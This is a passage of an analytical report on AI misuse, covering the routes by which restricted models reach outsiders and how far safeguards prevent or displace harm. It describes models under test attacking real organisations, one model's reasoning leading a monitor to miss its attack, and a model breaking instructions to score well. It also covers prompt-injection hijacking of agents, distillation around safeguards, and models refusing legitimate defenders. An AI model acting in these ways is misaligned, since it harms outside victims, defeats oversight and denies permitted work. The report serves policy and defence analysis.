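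The record of deliberate attacks strengthens her argument, because more documented attacks have so far come from testing the strongest models than from customers using them. Anthropic reported no cyberattack by outsiders using a Mythos-class model up to August 2026, but Mythos 5 attacked real organisations in two separate testing programmes.

The developers reply that the safeguards on their products would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5, the public version of the same model, would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate safeguard in Claude Code would have stopped two. OpenAI reports that its review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

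This reply answers well the fear that an ordinary customer's agent might do the same thing, but it does little to address Toner's concern about what happens inside companies, where the safeguards were off. The results also come from tests the developers ran themselves after the incidents, when they knew what to look for. Even then, one type of monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. The reply also doesn't fully cover the approved organisations that use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted.

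A monitor can watch a test and alert a person without changing what the model can do, so testers can use one even though they have to switch off safeguards that would spoil the measurement. AISI has since decided to introduce such live monitoring. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

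Anyone running an open-weight model could also cause such an accident by giving it a hacking exercise without properly restricting its internet access. GLM-5.3 has already broken its instructions in tests to get correct answers. An accident could go unreported if the person running the model kept no records. For now, though, the strongest models are closed, and their developers and official testers run them at a scale few others could afford.

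### How the damage compares with deliberate attacks

The worst deliberate attacks did more known harm than all the test incidents together. One theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate affected thousands of organisations. The test incidents led to confirmed break-ins at Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's first report and the outside systems in its fourth case. None of the accounts of the test incidents describes a ransom demand or a sale of stolen data. They also don't give the cost of the clean-up, so the harm can't be compared in money.

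Part of the reason is that the models were only trying to pass a test, and customer records or payment cards were no use for that. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, by which time many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had yielded little about the scorer. A criminal with administrator-level access to a site that distributes models and data to other companies would have had good reason to stay.

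Luck and other people's caution also limited the harm. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security firms, which routinely install new software to inspect it. In AISI's case, a person recognised the malicious code and refused it. The damage so far is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a similar accident could do. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of cooperating agents deliberately, and its own incident suggests how capable such groups could be.

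### Why biology has no equivalent so far

None of these organisations has reported a model under test releasing a dangerous organism or trying to. The most likely reason is that most biological tests ask only for answers, plans or designs. To cause harm with a dangerous answer, someone would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A model in a hacking exercise, by contrast, already has the tools to do harm and can reach real targets if it is connected to the internet.

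Anthropic's search of 481 million records is weak evidence about biological problems. The search included many tests outside cybersecurity, but the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a biological problem that left no such signs.

The difference may shrink as agents gain access to laboratories. In *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote and ran the instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. An agent that could also order materials could affect the physical world without a person carrying out each step. Its testers would need to control those orders and machines as carefully as its internet connection.

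## How do restricted models reach people who are not allowed to use them?

Containment can also fail when people gain access to a model its developer has closed to them. In 2026, outsiders gained access to one of Anthropic's most restricted models through a contractor, and criminals used Claude through other people's accounts. Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Theft of a model's weights would be harder to undo than any of these incidents.

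### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited the model to about 40 organisations. A group on the chat service Discord gained access the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). Bloomberg made this public two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), the group belonged to a community that looks for unreleased AI models, and it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

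A group without permission to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached it by combining one member's access as a worker for an Anthropic contractor with a guess about where the model was located, according to Fortune (2026). The guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. The group used the model continuously, but reportedly not for cyberattacks.

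Anthropic published its findings in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that contractors at data-labelling companies, which pay people to do tasks such as rating a model's answers, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, which is consistent with the period from 7 to 21 April. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

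Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those 90 minutes were less than 1% of the two weeks the access was open, so noticing the problem sooner would have helped far more than reacting faster.

The incident also matters for biology, because the contractors' route to Mythos Preview had no classifiers blocking dangerous biological requests. These classifiers were also missing from all of Anthropic's work with human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped any record being kept of what the classifiers would have flagged.

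Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised safety tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use. That argument is not very reassuring, and the search is better evidence, because many contractors evidently did use the models repeatedly. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each.

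Other outsiders have tried similar routes without success. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that such attackers target its suppliers, outside evaluators and programmes for approved users. Every organisation with early access therefore gives attackers another possible way in.

### Stolen keys and resellers

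An API key works for whoever holds it, so a thief can sell it or use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to come from them. The activist who attacked European political parties ran Claude on stolen keys for a month and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

Many keys are easy to find because companies accidentally leave them in public code or in the apps they publish. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for keys and passwords. In the cases Anthropic describes, attackers took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

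Resellers offer access to people who can't or don't want to buy it directly. They pass their customers' requests through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards, or they use stolen API keys. The developer can see the reseller's account but not the customer using it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Many customers may have harmless aims. A programmer in China, for example, might use a reseller because Anthropic does not sell Claude there.

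Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly passed the requests to a different model. Its software stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Operators that Anthropic banned came back quickly. After Anthropic shut down the hidden platform for biologists in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store customers' requests. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic "quickly shifted" to a second pool.

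Bans have little lasting effect partly because these networks are so large. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, so an operator loses little access when one account is banned. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together.

That requires records of what the accounts did. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had to compare many requests over time to catch several attackers who were using a customer's key against that customer. This is a reasonable case for storing data for 30 days, but doing so removes a privacy protection that some legitimate customers chose.

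An attacker might also hijack an approved customer's AI agent by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that if such hijacking were practical, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and that no major operation of this kind has come to light. GTG-50020's theft of an AI company's keys somewhat weakens this argument, because it relied on hidden instructions and gave the criminal free computing. But requests made with an ordinary customer's key would normally still be screened by the biological classifiers.

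### How answers become training data

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, so it can be done without the teacher's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In the simplest form, the student reads a task and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its error, or loss:

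loss for one token = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3. If further training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. After training on millions of answers, the student is more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on new tasks.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. Developers therefore often show users only a summary of the reasoning, and distillers look for ways to get the full version. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

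The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

### The campaigns against Claude and Gemini

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and described further campaigns in September:

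| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
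| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot's averaged 250,000 despite its larger total. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned from them.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. It used answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's earlier count, given in a June letter, was much lower, at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). If both counts are complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million exchanges in the last eight weeks of the period covered by the later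 count, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible given the reported peak, but Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

Some companies got Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, probably to collect customers' exchanges with Claude. During its earlier distillation campaign, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

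Google has faced distillation too. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning. It did not name those responsible, but said that distillation attempts came from companies and researchers around the world, so the practice is not limited to China.

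Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper published its article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian was not speaking for Alibaba, and Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

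Tian is right that the technique is common, and in February Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. But that does not answer the accusation that companies used thousands of false accounts to get around Anthropic's rules. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

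### Do dangerous abilities carry over without the safeguards?

In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely" to keep the original model's safeguards, and by September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. It also reported finding in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers used for training contain little about either subject.

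This is plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on programming and on carrying out long tasks. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on transcripts of Claude's work. According to ai.rud.is, the models improved clearly less at programming and hacking when Anthropic rewrote parts of the transcripts to make them less useful. The results for biology were mixed, so there is less reason for confidence there. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to bypass them.

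Distillation can't transfer a model's classifiers, monitoring or bans to the student, because they are not part of the answers the student is trained on. The student can learn to refuse if its training data contains enough refusals, but a developer who mostly asks the original model for programming help will collect few refusals and can delete them. The developer can also add its own safeguards, so whether a distilled model is safe depends on what its developer chooses to do.

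GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight models from two of the accused companies, refused none of the hacking tasks in outside tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but it doesn't show that distillation was the cause, since a company could also train a model entirely on its own data without teaching it to refuse.

A model's safeguards can limit what others gain by distilling it. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees then switched to another American company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic reports that they chose these models because they considered the safeguards weaker. GLM-5.3 was still very good at hacking.

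It is hard to tell how much of a distilled model's ability came from the model it was trained to copy. AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, yet Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Moonshot's known distillation campaigns relied mainly on the weaker Opus models. Unless Moonshot copied a stronger model undetected, it probably made much of the remaining progress itself. Stopping distillation might therefore have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro without preventing it.

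### Theft and leaks of weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

The LLaMA leak shows that restricting a release does little to protect weights once many people have them. It is weaker evidence about closed models, whose weights normally stay on computers the developer owns or rents. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see the state-backed groups it tracks directly attack frontier models that year. But a spy agency that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that no theft has happened.

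Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

Anthropic protects its model weights partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If a closed model were as large as Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, and a thief could copy 10 megabytes a second without raising an alarm, the theft would take about 39 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take 16 days, giving the developer much longer to notice. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights.

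Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. Its models run in more and more data centres, some with weaker security than others, and AI is making attackers more capable. Better controls on resellers and distillation would also make stolen weights more attractive, because the same abilities would be harder to get in other ways.

### How the routes blur the line between closed and open-weight models

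People who use a closed model without permission still depend on its developer, unless they train a copy of the model or steal its weights. The developer then loses control over their use.

| Route | What the outsider gets | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's access | Use of the closed model | Depends on the contractor's system | Yes, once it finds out |
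| Stolen key or reseller | Use of the closed model | Refusals and classifiers, though monitoring may point to the wrong person | Yes, but operators often return |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | Only those that the new developer adds | It can block further copying, but can't withdraw the new model |
| Theft of weights | The closed model itself | Refusals, which the thief can train away | No |

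Anyone can use a distilled model if its developer publishes the weights, as in the hypothetical case of Alder and Birch. Qwen 3.6 may be a real example, since Alibaba allegedly trained it on Claude's answers. Uren thought Qwen 3.6 could have replaced Claude in the OALABS case.

People can also use a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did the same with some users of programming tools. A criminal who used either company's online service might therefore have believed that an open-weight model was helping when it was Claude, and investigators who found only the criminal's records could make the same mistake. This can't happen to someone who runs downloaded weights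 on their own computer.

All four routes could matter for biology, but the evidence is strongest for contractors and resellers. Contractors had access to powerful models without biological classifiers, and scientists used resellers to get Claude's help with dual-use research. The distillation campaigns mostly targeted programming, reasoning and tool use, so any biological ability probably came as a side effect. Stolen weights could be especially useful for biology because the thief could run the model without the classifiers that block biological questions.

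## Do safeguards on closed models stop misuse or move it elsewhere?

Safeguards on closed models prevent some misuse, but some of the people they block turn to another model, and nobody has measured how many. As open-weight models improve, blocked users give up less by switching to them. Safeguards also hinder defenders, which offsets part of the benefit.

### A simple formula for displacement

Displacement is the movement of misuse to another model or method when someone blocks one route. A safeguard prevents only the blocked harm that doesn't reappear elsewhere:

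harm prevented = harm through a route × share blocked × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose people would do 100 units of harm a year through a closed model without safeguards. Safeguards block 80% of this harm, but half of the blocked harm happens anyway through other models. The safeguards then prevent 100 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 40 units. A developer that counted only the harm it blocked would estimate 80.

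The share displaced depends on how many blocked users switch and how much harm they can do with the substitute. If three quarters of them switch, and the substitute lets them do two thirds as much harm as before, the share displaced is ¾ × ⅔, or half. As open-weight models catch up, that share rises even if no more people switch:

| Harm possible with the substitute, compared with the closed model | Share displaced | Harm prevented |
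|---|---:|---:|
| One third as much | 25% | 60 |
| Two thirds as much | 50% | 40 |
| The same | 75% | 20 |

Better blocking makes up for little of this loss. If the safeguards in the last row blocked 100% instead of 80%, they would prevent 25 units instead of 20.

Safeguards can still be worth having for the months before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose they block misuse that would cause 40 units of harm every six months, but the blocked users turn to an open-weight model and cause 10 units in the first six months and 30 in the next six. The safeguards then prevent 30 units of harm in the first half of the year and 10 in the second. In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so safeguards on a new ability would prevent the most harm early, while defenders prepare.

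### What blocked users did next

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most protected models, Fable and Mythos, which is the broadest evidence that safeguards work. But attackers who avoided Fable could still use Opus, so some of the attacks recorded on Opus may have moved there because of Fable's safeguards.

The bird flu researcher is a more direct example. Anthropic says classifiers forced the researcher onto weaker models. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, another weak model. That choice fits Anthropic's account, though price might also explain it. The safeguards moved the work to other models without stopping it, but they probably still reduced the risk because the substitute was much worse.

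The clearest case of displacement to other companies' models is the hidden platform for biologists, which automatically sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Its developer wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. But the operator also went to great trouble to regain access to Claude after a ban, which suggests that the other models were not good enough for everything.

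The best cybersecurity example of misuse moving elsewhere is the attacker in the Cisco Talos study who turned to an "uncensored" model after a refusal. Anthropic's cases of conventional weapons development show how users can prepare for losing access to Claude. A China-based military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude and connected it to software for electronic warfare. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guided rockets had built a simulation toolkit that would keep working without Claude.

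These cases show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. A developer can see that its model refused a request, but usually can't see what the user does next. Its records look the same whether the user gives up or switches to a model on a private computer. Developers could learn more by comparing records of suspicious users, as Anthropic already does in some investigations, but this would reveal only moves between monitored services.

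### When a guarded model helps an unguarded one

An attacker can use a guarded closed model and an unguarded open-weight one together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that the two can do harmful tasks together that neither can do alone, without the attacker breaking the stronger closed model's safeguards.

One of the tests involved writing code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither exceeded about 3% alone. This was the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B improved only from 25% alone to 31% with Claude's help. Claude 3 Opus also generated the test problems and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks.

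*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found a similar effect with newer models. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of 50 harmful biology questions when asked directly, because it refused most of them. A weak model with GPT-5's help got about half of them right. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers. The set also included only questions that weak models usually got wrong, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on a typical set.

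A guarded model can also make an open-weight model more dangerous permanently. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a closed model's harmless answers and then tested them on hazardous chemistry. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (closed model's unrestricted score − score before)

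Training the open-weight model on the safeguarded closed model's answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model's score and that of the closed model without safeguards. For example, if those scores were 20 and 70, training would raise the open-weight model's score to about 40. Training on directly harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards reduced the closed model's help but did not eliminate it. The automated grading missed about half of the deliberately inserted errors, so the answers may have been less usable than their scores suggest.

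These results imply that displacement is harder to prevent, because a user can take only the refused part of a task to an open-weight model and keep getting help from the closed one with the rest. A better open-weight model may therefore increase the harm people can do with existing closed models. Testing each model separately would miss this increase.

Brown and colleagues found that monitoring a user's requests over time was a promising defence, because a pattern of requests may be suspicious even if each one looks innocent. The defence depends on knowing which requests come from the same person, which is difficult when resellers pool many customers or attackers switch between accounts.

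### Marginal risk: what does another model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond existing means, central to the debate about open-weight models. They argued that showing that such a model can give dangerous information is not enough, because the same information may be available from a web search or a closed model. They proposed six steps for assessing each kind of misuse:

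1. Identify the attacker and the method.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. When they applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight models had already caused clear harm and defences were weak.

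The low rating for software flaws depended on conditions that had changed by late 2026:

| The 2024 assessment | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No known case of attackers successfully automating the search for flaws with open-weight models | GTG-10007 searched for unknown flaws around the clock, but with Claude |
| Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Selected defenders had Mythos Preview from April; Kimi K3.1 Pro gave everyone comparable abilities by November |
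| Defenders will invest in using these tools | Those with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, but most organisations had no access to it |
| The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically | GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update |

The first row still supports a low rating, but the others give good reason to doubt it. The marginal risk of hacking from the best open-weight models is probably no longer low, at least compared with the guarded closed models available to the public. This judgement is based on the models' capabilities, because recorded attacks do not yet show a large increase from open-weight models.

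In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information. The 2025 laboratory trial also found no measurable gain on its core tasks. But novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, so the early studies are a poor guide to that part of the work.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

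A model's marginal risk depends heavily on which tools an attacker already has. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds a great deal for a hacker who has only a search engine, less for one who already gets help from Claude Opus, and even less for one who already runs GLM-5.3.

OpenAI used existing models as the baseline for judging the risk of gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene afterwards. But being unable to recall a model is also a reason to be strict about the total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the one before a "slippery slope", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the total could rise without anyone noticing.

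Competition makes this worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety policy formally allows it to consider how much risk a model would add to that from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

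Developers of both closed and open-weight models could use the possibility of displacement, where blocked misuse moves to another model, as an excuse. A closed developer could weaken its safeguards, arguing that blocked users would download GLM-5.3 instead. Z.ai could defend publishing GLM-5.3 by arguing that criminals already use Claude. Each might be right that its own decision has little effect, but the two decisions together would give attackers more options.

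Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, try to keep using marginal risk while limiting these problems. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has an interest in how people judge open-weight releases. They agree that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But they want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone. They also recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and regular reviews of whether small increases in risk have added up.

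Tse and colleagues would apply lighter checks to a release the further the model falls below the best closed models. One remaining weakness is that a model could be well below the frontier in 2027 and still be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. The comparison with closed models would miss such a model, so their proposed limits on absolute capability would have to catch it.

### What refusals cost defenders

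The formula for harm prevented leaves out the harm that safeguards cause by hindering defenders. If refusals led to 10 extra units of harm a year, the net benefit in the first example would be 30 units instead of 40. If open-weight models caught up and the harm prevented fell to 20, those 10 units would cancel half of the benefit.

Defenders have to study the same commands and malicious programs that attackers use, so their requests to a model can look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

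| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---:|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission or were defending a system, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. Attackers do lie about being security researchers, so ignoring an unsupported claim is reasonable, but treating it as a warning sign penalises honest users.

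Campbell and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of defenders' requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Open-weight models can refuse defenders too, although defenders can retrain them. The figures don't show how often current models refuse defenders, because all three models date from 2024 and the study counted vague or evasive answers as refusals.

Attackers may also exploit refusals. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, reports that some attackers now add text to their malware meant to make a defender's AI model refuse to analyse it.

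### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-known case of these safeguards blocking a defender is that of Hugging Face, whose attack logs contained many real attack commands and malicious programs. Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models that blocked its requests as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. It estimates that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, so a defender without a substitute model could have lost valuable time. In Campbell and colleagues' study, by contrast, models refused no log analysis. The log requests from the students in that study shared little wording with attacks, whereas Hugging Face had to submit the attack material itself.

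The same willingness to handle such material makes GLM-5.2 useful to attackers. In SaferAI's tests it refused none of the offensive tasks.

**Andrew Ng**, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues from this case that open-weight models make cyber defence easier and therefore increase safety. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he points out that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help the victim because of their guardrails, and an open-weight model did help. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would put more emphasis on using models responsibly than on making the models safe.

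The case supports the first part of his argument well, because Hugging Face needed help and got it from an open-weight model when closed models would not provide it. The case doesn't show that open-weight models increase safety overall, which also depends on how much they help attackers. The attack is also weak evidence against guardrails, since OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers for the test.

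Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a tested model of their own ready, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), calling open-source models the fastest way to give all defenders the capabilities that attackers already have. His company's business depends on open models, but the practical problem he described was real.

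### Does openness favour defenders?

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published three months before the attack, makes a more general case for openness. It argues that attackers will get powerful AI anyway, so open models and tools narrow the gap by giving defenders the same abilities. Organisations can run open models and tools privately, adapt them to their own systems and inspect how they reach decisions. Many people can also find and fix flaws in open software, while only the vendor can fix a closed product.

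The last point applies more to open software than to open weights, because anyone can read a program's source code, but downloading a model's weights doesn't make its reasoning easy to understand. The argument about access is stronger, because many organisations will never get early access to a model like Mythos, and an open-weight model may be the best they can use.

Whether this favours defenders depends on who can act faster. Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can monitor them and look for flaws before an attacker does. But even after defenders find a flaw, users stay exposed until they receive the fix. Open-weight models help most with defence when an organisation has the staff to use them and can update its software quickly. A small hospital with old equipment may benefit little from models that make its attackers more capable.

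Restricting open-weight models also hurts defenders. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool that worked. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. A ban would also do little to stop criminals, who could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

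### Could verified access solve the problem?

Developers of closed models mainly respond by identifying legitimate defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. WWT reports that both programmes loosen restrictions on authorised work such as analysing malware.

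This addresses a basic weakness that Campbell and colleagues found, which is that anyone can type that they are a defender. A developer can instead check an organisation's identity and attach the permission to its account. If such programmes work well, closed developers can keep strict safeguards for the public without leaving defenders to rely on weaker models. That would weaken Ng's argument considerably, because refusing defenders' requests would no longer be an unavoidable result of guardrails.

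Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training organisation SANS and co-author of a review of the Hugging Face attack, writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An organisation that applies for an exception only after a break-in may have to wait for approval while the attacker is still active.

Applying in advance would solve that problem, but defenders could still lose access when they need it. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access for almost three weeks in June 2026. Verification also doesn't change where the data goes. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the stolen credentials in its logs never left its own systems, which isn't possible with a model on another company's servers, even one that never refuses a request.

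## Where would safety effort prevent the most harm?

Basic security and faster patching probably prevent the most harm from hacking, because they work whichever AI model the attacker uses. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best-supported single measure against biological weapons. Controls on closed models, on open-weight releases and on testing programmes each deal mainly with one source of risk.

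### Why cyber and biology need different priorities

Cyberattacks are frequent and victims usually recover, so defenders can try a measure, see which attacks still get through and adjust. But a pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone discovered that a safeguard had failed, so safeguards against one have to be in place beforehand.

Delaying the release of an open-weight model helps more against cyber misuse than against biological misuse. Software makers can use a six-month delay to fix flaws. Vaccines and protective equipment for a new disease would take years to develop and distribute, even with AI's help, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP.

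One rough way to compare measures is to ask how many attacks each one can reach:

share of harm prevented = share of harm the measure reaches × share of that harm it stops

A weaker safety measure can prevent more harm than a stronger one if it has a wider reach. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard on closed models reaches 60% of the harm from AI-assisted attacks and stops half of it. It prevents 30% of the harm, minus any that attackers still cause by switching to other models. A security measure that reaches 90% of the harm and stops 40% of it prevents 36%, and attackers gain nothing by switching models.

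### Hacking: patching and basic security

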